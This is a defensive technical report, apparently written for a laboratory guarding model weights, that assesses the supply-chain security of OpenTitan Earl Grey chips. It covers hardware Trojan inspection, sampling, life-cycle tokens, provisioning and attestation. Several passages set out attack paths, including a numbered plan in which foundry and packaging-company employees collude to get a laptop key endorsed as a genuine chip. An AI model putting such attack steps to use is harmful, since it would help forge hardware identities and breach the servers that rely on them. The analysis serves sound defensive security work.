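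A design house can largely remove this problem before tapeout by telling its synthesis tools not to use the lookalike cells. An attacker could still insert one, but it would look different from the cell that belongs there. When Dorschel and colleagues banned all five pairs from their 28-nanometer design, its area grew by 0.013% and its power consumption by 0.022%. Makers of security chips seem to have little reason to avoid increases this small, and the laboratory should ask Nuvoton whether it banned the cells. The question will matter more for Earl Grey 2 if it moves to smaller transistors, since Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to become harder to tell apart as they shrink.

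Detecting changes in doping requires a different technique. Huang considers them invisible to electron microscopes, while Dorschel and colleagues point to special preparation methods that make doping visible. They disagree mostly about cost, since Dorschel and colleagues accept that producing such images evenly across a whole chip would be expensive and difficult.

All these comparisons need the final layout as a reference, including the position and type of every cell. Nuvoton, the foundry and whoever drew the layout presumably have it for Earl Grey. Google may also have a copy, but the public doesn't. The RTL can't replace the layout because it doesn't specify which cells the synthesis tools chose or where those cells were placed.

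Nuvoton could give the layout to an inspector under a confidentiality agreement and let the inspector publish the verdict. It could also publish a reduced version of the layout. Puschner and colleagues released simplified layout files for their four chips along with the images, so cell positions and names can be enough to check a chip without the foundry's internal drawings. But for a security chip, even a reduced file would show an attacker where to aim a laser, and it might disclose some of the private netlist constants.

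An outsider who has no layout can still compare chips with one another. This would reveal a substituted chip but not a change that all the chips share.

### Looking through the back of the chip

Electron microscopy destroys the chip, so an inspected chip cannot be used. Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a hardware engineer, developed his infrared method to avoid this. Silicon becomes transparent at wavelengths between about 1,000 and 1,100 nanometers, and an ordinary digital camera with its infrared filter removed can detect light in part of that range. Huang shines light at 1,070 nanometers through the bare back of a chip soldered to its board and photographs the reflection from the lowest metal layers. An exposure takes several seconds.

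However, the method cannot resolve individual gates. Huang reached about 1.1 micrometers per pixel, near the limit for this light, and a typical logic gate in a 28-nanometer process is only 0.8 micrometers tall. He could count memories and other large blocks, measure their size closely, and see differences in texture between regions of logic, but he would miss the two-gate change to Ibex. He demonstrated the method on a few chips without a blind trial, so there is no detection rate to compare with the 37 out of 40.

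Huang proposes combining the infrared images with self-tests built into the logic. A small Trojan might spoil a self-test's result. A Trojan that fakes the right result needs extra circuitry, which should be large enough to show up in infrared if the test mixes in enough information from normal operation. Huang roughly estimates that a few bits of stored state would be enough at 28 nanometers. The designers would have to build the test into the chip before tapeout.

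The method needs a package that leaves the back of the silicon exposed, which is common in phones, but Google and Nuvoton haven't announced what kind of package Earl Grey has. It also needs a reference image. The public documents give the sizes of Earl Grey's memories, so an inspector could at least check that the expected memories are there and look for large blocks that don't belong. A finer check requires the layout or a picture of a chip known to be good. One way to get such a picture is to photograph a chip in infrared, then take it apart under an electron microscope and compare it with the layout.

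### Can anyone check open hardware the way they check open software?

Huang argues that publishing a chip's design doesn't let users verify their own chip the way publishing source code lets them verify their software. A software user can compile the source, compare the hash with that of the file on disk, and then run that same file. This checks the exact copy in use and is easy to repeat. A chip user can only have a different chip of the same type destroyed and examined, or send their own to a specialized facility and trust everyone who handles it on the way back. Either way, they can't be sure that the chip they run matches the one that was checked. Huang titled a 2019 talk on the problem *Open Source Is Insufficient to Solve Trust Problems in Hardware*.

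Google describes OpenTitan chips as "independently verifiable" and cites design verification and top-level testing as evidence, both of which concern the design. Outsiders can repeat those simulations, but they can't establish that the chip in a particular server matches what they simulated, which is Huang's point.

Google also notes that anyone who wants control of the whole process may manufacture OpenTitan themselves. This would remove the need to trust Nuvoton, but hardly anyone owns a foundry, so most would have to trust another supplier instead. Loading the design onto an FPGA is cheaper. The FPGA's maker can't easily plant a Trojan in the privilege check, because it doesn't know which part of the chip will hold that circuit. However, an FPGA lacks Earl Grey's analog sensors and protected fuses, so it would be a poor choice for a server that strangers can physically access.

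Software checks also require more trust than the comparison suggests, because the user has to trust the hardware and compiler of the computer that produces the hash. This weakens the contrast between software and chips, but it doesn't make the chip easier to verify. It means the software check also relies on hardware that is hard to verify.

Huang himself gives perhaps the best reply. He thinks infrared inspection works best on open designs, because with a closed chip the inspector doesn't know what should be there. On this view, openness is necessary for a good check but not sufficient, and a chip maker who published a reference image would make checking hardware somewhat more like checking software.

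Huang writes for users who hold the device, manage their own keys and trust no vendor, a group he acknowledges is a minority. The laboratory, by contrast, can't point a camera at a server in someone else's data center. It could send an inspector to photograph the chip on its board and record the chip's public key. The laboratory would then have to trust the inspector and assume that nobody replaced the chip after the visit, though a replacement would at least need the same key to pass as the original.

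### How many chips to destroy

Since destructive inspection can cover only a sample, its value depends on how many chips in the batch are altered. Suppose an attacker has altered 1% of a large batch, and an inspector picks chips at random and recognizes every altered one. Each pick has a 99% chance of being clean, so the chance of missing the problem after *n* picks is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times:

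```
P(at least one altered chip found) = 1 - 0.99^n
n = 299:  1 - 0.99^299 = 0.95
```

The inspector must therefore destroy 299 chips to have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. The number needed is roughly three divided by the fraction of chips that were altered, so it would rise to about 3,000 if only 0.1% of the batch were altered.

If the change is in the masks, every chip has it, and examining one chip thoroughly is enough to find it. Sampling is impractical for finding a single substituted chip. In a batch of 100,000, a sample of 299 has about a 0.3% chance of including that chip, and the inspector would have to destroy 95,000 chips to raise the chance to 95%.

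Puschner and colleagues needed an average of about 40 hours per chip for imaging and computation. At that rate, a single microscope running day and night would take more than 16 months to inspect 299 chips, even though the region inspected on each is only one or two square millimeters. The sample size of 299 also assumes that the inspector recognizes every altered chip. If the inspector recognized only 70% of them, the sample would have to grow to 427, and if the attacker had used cells that look identical, no number of images would be enough.

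The sample must also be random, because a manufacturer that selects the chips can select unaltered ones. A researcher who removes chips from Chromebooks avoids that problem but learns only about the batches that went into Chromebooks. An attacker interested in model weights would probably alter the batches meant for data centers instead. Destroying a few chips to inspect them is good protection against a change to the whole run, but it gives the laboratory almost no protection against someone who wants to get into one particular server.

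### Fraunhofer's attacks on real chips

Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute for applied security, has examined Earl Grey silicon in its laboratory, but to test its resistance to attack rather than to check that it matches the design. *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes how the institute's engineers assumed a very capable attacker with the chip in hand and tried to extract keys or disrupt the chip's operation. They tested both engineering samples and production chips.

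The testers first exposed the silicon with chemicals and precision milling. They located the parts worth attacking by detecting the faint light that transistors emit when they switch. They then used side-channel analysis, which infers a key from physical traces of the computation such as power consumption, and fault injection, which uses laser or electromagnetic pulses to make a circuit miscalculate at a chosen moment. The targets included the Ibex processor, the memory, the cryptographic accelerators and OTBN, the coprocessor for the large-number arithmetic used in public-key signatures. lowRISC supplied firmware written for these tests.

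Fraunhofer AISEC describes its methods in much more detail than its results. It reports "several hardening measures" and improvements to the test tools, but doesn't say which attacks succeeded, how much effort they took or what the fixes were. It says the measures benefit future tapeouts and deployments. Engineers can add some protections to existing chips through software, but a change to the RTL or the ROM helps only later chips. The chips now in use may therefore have weaknesses that Fraunhofer, Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton know about but the laboratory doesn't. The laboratory should ask which measures apply to the chip revision in its server.

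Fraunhofer worked with the design teams of Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton on the evaluation, and has since joined the OpenTitan coalition as a testing partner. It credits two programs, APECS and the Trusted Electronic Bavaria Center, with investment in laboratory equipment, but doesn't say who paid for the evaluation. None of this makes the work unreliable, since evaluators often need the designers' help, but it was not fully independent. The better safeguard is the open-source test framework, which would let another laboratory with the equipment and some chips repeat the attacks and publish the results.

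Fraunhofer's work shows how well the design withstands attack, but not whether the chips match the published design. An altered copy of Earl Grey may resist every laser pulse and still open its debug port to anyone who knows the secret value, while a faithful copy may leak its keys to a skilled attacker. Fraunhofer had chips with the silicon exposed, which is the first step in an image comparison, but it hasn't reported comparing them with the layout.

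### Formal certification

The relevant certifications are FIPS 140, the North American standard for cryptographic modules, and Common Criteria, an international scheme in which a licensed laboratory evaluates a product against stated security claims and a national authority certifies the result. lowRISC says that OpenTitan "has been designed to meet" the requirements of such certifications, which is a statement of intent. In July 2026 lowRISC described the project as containing "security certified" designs, but it didn't name a certificate.

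No certificate for Earl Grey seems to be public. In early September 2026, sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), a copy of the official list of modules under review, had 185 visible entries, and none mentioned OpenTitan or Earl Grey. This is weak evidence, because another 16 entries were hidden and the list doesn't cover modules that have already passed. Vendors may also use unfamiliar names. For example, one of Google's entries is a random number generator called B227, and the list doesn't show which product contains it.

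Fraunhofer's account mentions a laboratory site certified to EAL7, the highest assurance level in Common Criteria. That certificate covers the premises where the engineers work, not the chip.

Nuvoton's NPCT7xx TPM, a different product from Earl Grey, holds a French Common Criteria certificate at EAL4+, valid from April 2026 to April 2031, according to sec-certs' 2026 entry. The entry shows what a similar certificate could add for Earl Grey. One listed component, AVA_VAN.4, means that evaluators tested the product against attackers of moderate ability. Another, ALC_DVS.2, covers security measures at the sites that develop and produce it, which gives the laboratory evidence about the factory that it can't get from the source code. Evaluators would still be checking procedures and samples, not the chip in the server. If Nuvoton offers the laboratory a certificate, the laboratory should check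 that the product name and revision on it match that chip.

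## Testing and locking the chips on the way through the factory

Technicians who test a new chip need more access to it than anyone should have afterwards. For a scan test, designers link the chip's one-bit storage cells into long chains. The test machine shifts a pattern into the chains, runs the clock briefly and shifts the result out. A wrong bit points to a manufacturing defect, but the machine could shift out a secret key in the same way.

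Chip makers need test access to find defective chips, but if they leave it open, anyone holding a chip can copy its identity. The problem is harder because outside companies often run the test machines. The security model in OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* doesn't rely on the foundry or the outsourced assembly and test company (OSAT) to keep secrets.

OpenTitan therefore tests the chip before it has any root secrets. The test machine then sets fuses that close the test access, and the chip gets its secrets only after that.

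### The life-cycle states

Each time the chip starts, a block called the life-cycle controller reads the life-cycle state from fuses and switches functions on or off to match. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* groups these functions into scan and similar tests, back doors that bypass the normal protection of flash and other permanent memory, debugging (which lets an outsider take control of the processor), and the processor's ability to run code.

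| State | Scan tests | Memory back doors | Debugging | Processor | Ways out, apart from SCRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAW | Closed | Closed | Closed | Off | TEST_UNLOCKED0, with the raw-unlock token |
| TEST_UNLOCKED 0–7 | Open | Open, except in 7 | Open | On | TEST_LOCKED or RMA, no token; DEV, PROD or PROD_END, with the test-exit token |
| TEST_LOCKED 0–6 | Closed | Closed | Closed | Off | TEST_UNLOCKED, with the test-unlock token; DEV, PROD or PROD_END, with the test-exit token |
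| DEV | Closed | Closed | Open | On | RMA, with the repair token |
| PROD | Closed | Closed | Closed | On | RMA, with the repair token |
| PROD_END | Closed | Closed | Closed | On | None |
| RMA | Open | Open | Open | On | None |
| SCRAP | Closed | Closed | Closed | Off | None |

Any chip can go to SCRAP without a token or its owner's consent. Someone who can reach the controller's test port can therefore destroy the chip, but this doesn't reveal anything stored on it.

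Chips can't go back to an earlier state, because nobody can clear a fuse bit. An attacker might instead try to make the chip misread its fuses at startup. According to OpenTitan, the fuse controller reads the life-cycle fuses three times, the last time in reverse order, and compares the results. If the bits don't form a valid state, the chip behaves as if it were in SCRAP. Making all the bits read as zero only puts the chip in the RAW state, in which the processor doesn't run.

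### From the wafer to production

OpenTitan's *Provisioning System* describes two rounds of testing. The first happens while the chips are still part of the wafer. The test machine sends the raw-unlock token through JTAG, a standard test and debug port, and the chip restarts in TEST_UNLOCKED0. Technicians test the circuits and calibrate the analog parts. The machine then gives the chip a device identifier, the test-unlock and test-exit tokens, and a secret that lets the factory recognize it later. The tokens come from the provisioning appliance, a local server with an HSM.

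Before the wafers go to the company that packages the chips, the machine can move each chip to TEST_LOCKED0, which is as closed as RAW. OpenTitan makes this step optional, but without it, chips stolen in transit would have all their test access open.

After packaging, the OSAT's machine sends the test-unlock token, and the chip restarts in TEST_UNLOCKED1. The machine repeats the tests and loads a program that writes most of the non-secret fuse settings, including the public keys for secure boot. It then sends the test-exit token to move the chip to PROD, where personalization begins. A chip meant for software development can go to DEV instead.

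A chip can be locked for shipping up to seven times, because each numbered state works only once. The receiving factory can also detect tampering by checking the number. If somebody on the delivery route uses the test-unlock token to unlock a chip shipped in TEST_LOCKED0 and then locks it again, the chip will arrive in TEST_LOCKED1, and nobody can return it to TEST_LOCKED0.

### What the tokens protect against

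Each token has 128 bits, and the chip stores only its hash. The chip allows only 24 transition attempts in its lifetime, including legitimate ones, and counts each attempt before checking the token. Someone who used all 24 attempts to guess a token would have about a 1 in 10^37 chance of success.

OpenTitan's documents differ on what happens when the attempts run out. The controller's description says the chip stays in its current state, while OpenTitan's *Registers* says the state reads as SCRAP. OpenTitan's *Life Cycle Controller Technical Specification* refers readers to separate documentation for the version in Earl Grey 1.0.0, and that documentation is the right place to settle such details.

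The raw-unlock token has to work before anyone has written to the fuses, so it is a netlist constant that every chip shares. The Silicon Creator can't change it without new masks. If the token leaks, a thief can use it to unlock a stolen chip, but only if the chip is still in RAW.

The Silicon Creator can choose whether the test-unlock and test-exit tokens are unique to each chip. The test machine handles them unencrypted, so its operator could record them. If a production lot shares one test-unlock token, an operator who records it can unlock every locked chip in the lot. OpenTitan requires the manufacturer to document how it uses these tokens and how often it replaces them, and the laboratory can ask Nuvoton for that document.

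Each chip has its own repair token. In the first version of the procedure, described in OpenTitan's *manuf testplan*, the chip generated the token and exported it in encrypted form. In the newer version, the provisioning appliance generates the token, gives the chip only a hash of it and doesn't keep the unencrypted token. Both versions leave the manufacturer with an encrypted copy that only an offline HSM can decrypt. The newer version also requires trust in the appliance, which briefly holds the unencrypted token.

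### Why the root secrets come last

A scan test could shift the root key out of the chip, even if the chip had generated the key itself. In all test states, hardware therefore stops software from reading or writing the fuses for the root key and the repair token. OpenTitan's *Manufacturing Firmware* lists these fuses as empty until the last manufacturing stage, which a chip can reach only in the DEV, PROD, PROD_END or RMA state.

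OpenTitan acknowledges that this barrier blocks normal access by software but not scan access, so a malicious tester could get around it. The tester would find no root key to steal at that point, but might be able to plant one. As a further defense, the controller checks at startup that a chip in a test state has no locked root secrets.

The personalization program might not detect a planted key. In OpenTitan's *ft_personalize.c*, the program checks whether the secrets are already in place and skips writing them if they are, probably so that operators can resume an interrupted run. A chip whose planted key survived the move to PROD could then receive a genuine certificate. The attack looks difficult, because the attacker would also have to get past the startup check and control the secrets stored in flash. But the risk means that the test companies' conduct still matters, even though they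 never receive the chip's secrets.

In PROD, the program has the chip generate its root key and then locks the part of the fuses that holds it. From then on, software can't read the key, and only the hardware that derives other keys can use it.

### Opening a chip for repair

In return material authorization (RMA), a customer sends a faulty chip back for analysis. The Silicon Creator reads the chip's identifier, finds the matching encrypted token in its database and decrypts it at an offline site. The token must never leave the secure environment unencrypted. Once the chip accepts the token, engineers regain full test and debug access.

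A dishonest employee could use this procedure to open a chip from the laboratory's server. Before the chip enters RMA, however, its hardware erases all the data partitions in flash, along with the creator, owner and isolated partitions, which removes the owner's software and stored data.

The chip's keys change as well. The first step of the key derivation in OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*, slightly simplified, is:

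```
CreatorRootKey = KDF( root key in fuses,
                      secret in flash | life-cycle state, debug mode, ROM hash |
                      device identifier | ROM_EXT value | secret in gates )
```

The hardware represents the life-cycle state by a random constant, which it uses to derive keys. DEV and RMA each have their own constant, while PROD and PROD_END share one. A chip that moves to RMA therefore derives new keys from the same root key, and its certificate no longer matches them.

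An employee with scan access might still extract the root key and repeat the calculation on another computer, using the constant for PROD, which every chip in the run shares. But nobody can recreate the old keys without the 256-bit secret that was erased from flash. Even if the erasure failed, the chip itself would derive the wrong keys.

The erasure depends on the flash array, one of the chip's closed parts. Williams, in *[sw,tests] Enter RMA LC_STATE and check flash access and wipe*, added a test that writes data to every flash partition, moves the chip from DEV to RMA and checks that the data is gone. In simulation, such a test covers only a model of the flash. Nuvoton could run it on production chips and publish the result.

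### Choosing between PROD and PROD_END

PROD_END works exactly like PROD except that the chip can never enter RMA. A stolen repair token is useless, and the owner no longer depends on the Silicon Creator to guard its token database and offline HSM. But nobody can regain debug access if the chip fails. A data center with a series of unexplained failures might want that access to find out whether the cause is wear, a design flaw or an attack.

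Neither OpenTitan state allows temporary debugging. OpenTitan rejected it because an outsider with debug access could take control of the chip without the processor detecting it. Caliptra does have a debug-unlock state for production chips, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*.

PROD_END probably has a modest benefit for the laboratory, because a chip in RMA has already lost the keys an attacker would want. PROD_END mainly protects against an undiscovered flaw in the erasure or the key derivation. It also prevents attackers from using an opened chip to study the private constants or practice physical attacks. These are reasonable grounds for choosing PROD_END for servers that handle valuable weights. The operator could keep some PROD chips elsewhere in its fleet for failure analysis.

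The operator has to choose between PROD and PROD_END before production, because a PROD chip can't become a PROD_END chip later. OpenTitan's factory procedure puts chips in PROD, so a buyer who wants PROD_END should specify it in the order.

### What a buyer can read from the chip

The life-cycle controller's test port works in every state, even SCRAP. A server builder with access to the chip's pins can use it to read the chip's life-cycle state, number of transition attempts, device identifier and revision, and to check whether the chip has its root secrets. OpenTitan also lists a 256-bit field for manufacturing records.

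| Failure | Danger | What to read |
|---|---|---|
| Chip shipped in TEST_UNLOCKED | Anyone with the chip has full test and debug access | Life-cycle state |
| Chip shipped in DEV | Debug access is open and the chip can still sign reports | Life-cycle state |
| Somebody used a leaked token in transit | The chip may contain altered settings | Transition count, compared with the rest of the batch |
| Chips disappeared between factories | A thief can study them or try to sell them as genuine | Device identifier, compared with the vendor's records |
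| Factory didn't lock the root secrets | Software can read or replace them | Identity state, which reads BLANK |
| Factory didn't lock the configuration fuses | Software may be able to set further bits | Lock digests in the fuses |
| Engineering sample sold as a production chip | It may lack later fixes | Revision number and test-chip unlock bit |

DEV is more dangerous for the laboratory than TEST_UNLOCKED. A chip in TEST_UNLOCKED can't use its key manager, so it can't produce a valid report. A chip in DEV can use its key manager, and the factory procedure also allows personalization in that state. If the provisioning authority endorses such a chip, the chip will have a genuine certificate and an open debug port. The laboratory should ask Nuvoton how to tell DEV chips from production chips by their certificates.

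The expected transition count depends on the chip's route. A chip locked once for transit should show four transitions: raw unlock, lock, unlock and exit. Unlocking and relocking it on the way would add two more. Failed attempts and legitimate retries also add to the count, so a high number warrants investigation but doesn't prove tampering. The count won't reveal a stolen token that hasn't been used on the chip.

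Missing chips are mainly the vendor's responsibility, since only the vendor knows how many each factory sent and received. The identifier can contain the wafer lot and the chip's position on the wafer, so the vendor can make a precise list. But the identifier isn't secret, and an impostor could copy one from a legitimate chip, so a match is useful only together with a valid endorsement.

The fuse locks need the most care. When the factory locks a part of the fuses, the hardware calculates a digest of that part's contents and stores it there. A digest of zero means the part is still unlocked. If the test tokens were not locked, the chip could not use a token to leave the test states, so a chip in PROD must have that lock. To check the locks on the configuration fuses, the buyer has to run software that reads the digests.

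The chip's certificate helps only partly. It contains hashes of the configuration fuses, but the factory creates it before writing the last few settings. OpenTitan's personalization program fills in the values those settings are supposed to have, so the certificate will show the correct hash even if the factory then skips the final step.

The laboratory can ask the server builder to record these readings and the chip's public key when installing the chip, and to take the readings again whenever somebody replaces the motherboard. An altered chip could return false values, but the readings should catch an honest factory's mistakes, which are probably more common.

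## Giving an OpenTitan chip its identity and certificate

Once a chip is in the PROD state, its test access is closed, but the laboratory still can't tell it from an imitation. The chip needs its own key pair and an endorsement of the public key. The endorsement is harder, because the authority receives a public key from a test machine and must decide whether the private key is inside a genuine chip or somewhere else, such as a factory employee's laptop.

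OpenTitan puts a secret into each chip during the first round of testing, while the chip is still part of the wafer. In the second round, after packaging, the chip must prove it has the secret before the authority endorses its key.

### The tester, the appliance and the chip

In OpenTitan's provisioning specification, the test machine carries every message between the chip and the provisioning appliance. The appliance's HSM signs the endorsements. One cloud service authenticates the appliance and supplies its secrets, and another keeps a registry of finished certificates. Because factory connections can fail, the appliance must be able to store messages and send them later.

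The specification trusts only the chip and the appliance with secrets. Whoever runs the tester may read, delay or alter anything that passes through it. The tester also loads the personalization program. The ROM runs that program only if it has an authorized signature, so the operator can't substitute one that copies out the keys.

lowRISC publishes software for the factory side in a repository called opentitan-provisioning. A package listing from OpenTitan (2024) shows its main parts, including the appliance service, a buffer and a Secure Provisioning Module. This module signs with the manufacturer's private key, according to its documentation from OpenTitan, and each product variant has its own configuration file. The module can work with a real HSM or with SoftHSM, a software imitation for development. The presence of this code in a factory is therefore no proof that the factory's signing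 key is in protected hardware.

### From device identifier to certificate

The sequence below follows OpenTitan's wiki page on its provisioning system. The tester first opens a session with the appliance, using a password-like token for the product variant. The two machines can also authenticate each other with certificates, but this is optional.

At wafer test, the tester reads the chip's 256-bit device identifier. Under OpenTitan's description of chip identities, the first half has a fixed format: 16 bits for the Silicon Creator, 16 for the product, 64 for the individual chip and 32 for a checksum. The second half depends on the product variant's requirements. The checksum catches reading errors, but anyone can calculate it, so it doesn't prevent forgery.

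The appliance then derives the two test tokens and a 256-bit wafer authentication secret. The tester passes them to the chip, which stores the secret in flash. OpenTitan's *flash_info_fields.c* assigns the secret its own flash page, separate from the seeds for the chip's identity keys.

The appliance probably calculates these values from master seeds in its HSM, since the published setup commands load one seed for low-security tokens and another for high-security ones. An appliance at the packaging site with the same seeds could then recalculate each chip's secret, so the factories wouldn't have to send each other a list of secrets. The commands include example seeds for testing. If a manufacturer copied those into a production HSM, anyone who read the documentation would have most of what they needed to calculate every chip's secret.

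After packaging, the chip enters PROD and generates its root key. In OpenTitan's *personalize.c*, the program draws two random values from the chip's own generator, and the root key is their bitwise combination. Storing the key in two parts makes it harder to recover from the chip's power consumption. The program turns on health checks for the noise source, takes in fresh noise between the two draws and rejects suspicious results, such as a 64-bit word of all ones. One check on the results repeatedly tests the first word of the second value for zero instead of testing each word in turn, apparently because of a typing mistake. This has negligible practical effect, but outsiders could not have noticed it if the firmware were closed.

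The chip next derives its Creator Identity. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* describes the calculation roughly as follows:

```
id          = MAC(salt, seed derived from the root key)
repeat        c = DRBG(random seed in flash, id)
until         c <= n - 2
private key = c + 1
public key  = (c + 1) x G
```

MAC stands for message authentication code, a checksum that only someone with the secret key can calculate. DRBG is a deterministic generator, so the same inputs always produce the same numbers. G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve, and n is the number of points that G generates. The chip can repeat the calculation whenever it needs the private key.

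In OpenTitan's personalization program, the chip then prepares three certificates. The first covers the Creator Identity and contains hashes of the fuse settings. If it uses the usual X.509 format, it needs a signature from outside the chip. The chip signs the other two itself, one for the ROM_EXT and one for the owner's software. Neither program is running yet, so the tester supplies their hashes. A dishonest operator would gain little by supplying false hashes, because the keys in these certificates also depend on them.

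According to the wiki, the chip "signs" the unsigned certificate data with a key derived from the wafer authentication secret. This "signature" is probably a MAC, as in the specification, because the appliance can calculate the same secret. The tester forwards the data and the tag to the appliance, which also calculates the tag. If the operator has replaced the public key in transit, the tags won't match and the appliance does not sign. Otherwise, it endorses the first certificate and returns it through the tester.

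The published program stores the returned certificate without checking its signature, although in the specification the chip verifies a tag on it. The operator could therefore install the wrong certificate. This would only make the chip useless for attestation, because the laboratory would see that the certificate's key didn't match the chip's signatures.

### Which procedure the production line uses

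The specification and the published code use the same basic method, but the specification allows either the chip or the appliance to generate the secrets, while the code has the chip generate them. The specification also relies on an unnamed "authentication function" and treats its parameters as outside the scope of the public document. The wiki supplies the missing detail, which is the wafer authentication secret.

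The wiki describes authenticating the unsigned certificates with the wafer secret, but the published personalization program, which sends them to the tester, contains no such step. The wiki and the program may correspond to different versions, or a vendor may add the step in its own code. If the appliance signs certificates that arrive without an authentication tag, the tester's operator can get a key from a laptop endorsed without anyone's help.

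Google and Nuvoton do not seem to have said publicly which procedure the production line uses. The best guess is a version of the opentitan-provisioning code, because the repository existed by October 2024, four months before production began, and the project would have had little reason to write a second system. But Nuvoton may have changed the code privately, as the license allows. The laboratory needs Nuvoton to confirm that the appliance rejects any certificate without a valid tag.

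### Secrets from the appliance or from the chip

In the specification's injection method, the chip creates a temporary key pair and sends the public key to the appliance with a tag. The appliance checks the tag, generates the chip's secrets, encrypts them so that only the temporary private key can decrypt them, and sends them with a finished certificate. The chip accepts the message only if the sender's key is on a list in the signed personalization program. The tester carries the secrets in encrypted form, but the appliance has had access to them unencrypted.

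With self-generation, the secrets never leave the chip. The appliance receives only the public key and certificate data.

*A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys* (Richardson, 2025) compares the same choices for electronic devices in general. When a device makes its own key, the production line may have to wait for the certificate authority to answer. A factory that makes the keys can prepare keys and certificates in advance, so a slow connection doesn't stop production. It can also check the quality of its random numbers more easily. But its employees or equipment may leak the keys, which makes the factory a more valuable target. If the factory installs each key immediately and never stores it, thieves have less time to steal it, but the factory loses most of the speed advantage.

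| | Injection | Self-generation |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the secrets | Appliance and chip | Chip |
| Speed | An HSM generates secrets much faster | The line waits for the chip and the signature |
| Source of randomness | The HSM, often a certified one | The chip's own noise source |
| Main danger | Somebody copies the secrets outside the chip | The chip generates predictable secrets |

Richardson also describes a method in which the chip supplier installs a secret seed and shares it with the device maker. Both can derive the same key pair from the seed, so the device maker can prepare certificates in another country without handling the chips. The drawback is that the secret seeds have to be sent from the supplier to the device maker.

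SIM cards have a similar weakness, because a card and its phone network share a secret key. In 2015 The Intercept reported, citing documents from Edward Snowden, that British and American intelligence agencies had broken into the network of Gemalto, then the largest SIM maker, and stolen keys in bulk. According to the report, they collected many of the keys while Gemalto was sending them to phone companies. Anyone with a SIM's key could decrypt calls recorded over the air without touching the phone. Gemalto investigated and concluded that an attack had probably taken place, but that it had reached only office networks and could not have led to a massive theft of keys.

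The risk for an injected OpenTitan chip would be smaller, because nobody needs a second copy of its private key. The appliance can delete the secrets as soon as the chip has them. However, a buyer can't verify the deletion, and someone with a copy of the key could impersonate that chip for as long as relying parties accept its certificate.

A flaw in Infineon's security chips, known as ROCA, shows what can go wrong when chips make their own keys. Nemec, Sys and colleagues described it in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017). The chips generated RSA keys, which depend on two large secret prime numbers. Finding such primes is slow on a small processor, and Infineon's software library took a shortcut by building each prime in this form:

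```
p = k x M + (65537^a mod M)
```

M is a product of many small primes and is the same in every chip that makes keys of a given size. Only k and a are random, and in a 256-bit prime they contain about 99 random bits, far fewer than a properly chosen prime would have. The structure also shows in the public key, so anyone could recognize a vulnerable key immediately. Nemec and colleagues estimated that recovering a 2048-bit private key would take under 100 years on one processor core, and an attacker can divide that work among thousands of cores. Some affected products had FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria certificates, and Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 750,000 identity cards.

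OpenTitan's attestation keys can't have the ROCA flaw because they are elliptic-curve keys. Almost any number in the right range can serve as the private key, so the chip doesn't have to find primes and has less reason to take shortcuts. Reviewers can also read OpenTitan's key-generation code, whereas Infineon kept its own code private. But they can't read the design of the noise source, and a predictable source would be as damaging as ROCA and harder to recognize from the public keys.

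Injecting secrets doesn't fully protect them against a poor noise source, because the chip uses its own random numbers to create the temporary key that protects the delivery. Someone who can predict those numbers and has recorded the encrypted message can calculate the temporary private key and read the secrets. An accidental weakness would still be harder to exploit than if the chip generated its own secrets, because the attacker would also need the recording. But a foundry that had planted a predictable source would only need a copy of the tester's traffic.

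Having each chip generate its own secrets is probably better for the laboratory, because it removes one place where somebody could copy them. Both methods depend on the chip's random numbers, and both require the laboratory to trust the appliance, because it controls which keys get endorsed.

### Collusion between the foundry and the packaging company

OpenTitan's specification doesn't rely on the foundry or the OSAT to keep secrets, but it does assume that they won't collude to defeat chip authentication. The wiki's procedure depends on this assumption because the wafer tester handles the wafer authentication secret, while the tester at the OSAT can request an endorsement from the appliance but isn't supposed to know the secret. The wafer tester almost certainly handles the secret unencrypted, because a new chip has no key to decrypt it.

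Two dishonest employees could combine what they have:

1. The employee at wafer test records one chip's device identifier and wafer authentication secret.
2. The employee at the OSAT generates a key pair on a laptop. They prepare an unsigned certificate with the chip's identifier and the fuse hashes that genuine chips have.
3. They use the wafer secret to calculate a valid tag and send everything to the appliance through the tester.
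4. The appliance finds that the tag is correct and signs. The employees list the real chip as defective and destroy it, so that its identifier doesn't appear twice.

The specification says its designers considered "some mitigations" against collusion but doesn't describe them. The assumption also may not hold, because foundries often leave wafer testing to another company, and the same OSAT may do both rounds. That company would then have everything it needs. Neither Google nor Nuvoton has named the companies that test Earl Grey, so outsiders can't rule this out.

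Even two separate companies may not fail independently. Suppose each has a 1 in 50 chance of having an employee willing to do this. If the risks are unrelated, the chance that both do is 1 in 2,500, and the employees would still have to find each other. But a government that can give orders to both companies, or a hacker who has broken into both, doesn't need willing employees at both.

The OSAT might also learn the secret without an accomplice. The secret is already in the chip's flash when the OSAT unlocks the chip for testing, and scan tests, debugging and the memory back doors are open on an unlocked chip. The attack would work if any of these could read the page that contains the secret. The OSAT might also get the secret from the appliance. Its tester needs the test-unlock token, and at wafer test a single request returns both that token and the wafer secret. If the appliance at the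 packaging site also returns both, the OSAT can get the secret by making the same request. The laboratory should find out whether that appliance withholds the secret and whether anyone has tried to read the page on an unlocked chip.

The foundry could also act alone in a different way, by building a noise source whose output it can predict. It could then work out the root keys that chips generate for themselves. It would also need the other inputs to the key derivation, but these are either random numbers from the same source, values readable from the chip, or part of the design it manufactures. The chips would pass authentication normally, and the foundry could calculate their private keys afterwards.

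### What an attacker could do with a false endorsement

The laptop now has a private key that the authority has certified as belonging to a genuine chip. It can use this key to sign certificates for the ROM_EXT and the owner's software, and can put the hashes that the laboratory expects in those certificates.

The attacker also has to get the laptop to answer the laboratory's attestation request in place of the server. An employee of the data center could do this by redirecting the request. One false endorsement is enough for many such attacks, because the attacker can copy the private key to any number of computers and use it against any relying party that trusts the same authority. OpenTitan's certificate format sets the end date to the last day of the year 9999, so the certificate remains valid until someone discovers the fraud and revokes it.

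The false endorsement doesn't reveal the private key of any real chip, so the attacker can't decrypt data that a real chip has protected. It doesn't let the attacker sign firmware either. If the server builder recorded the public key of the chip it installed, and the laboratory accepts only that key, the laboratory will reject the laptop.

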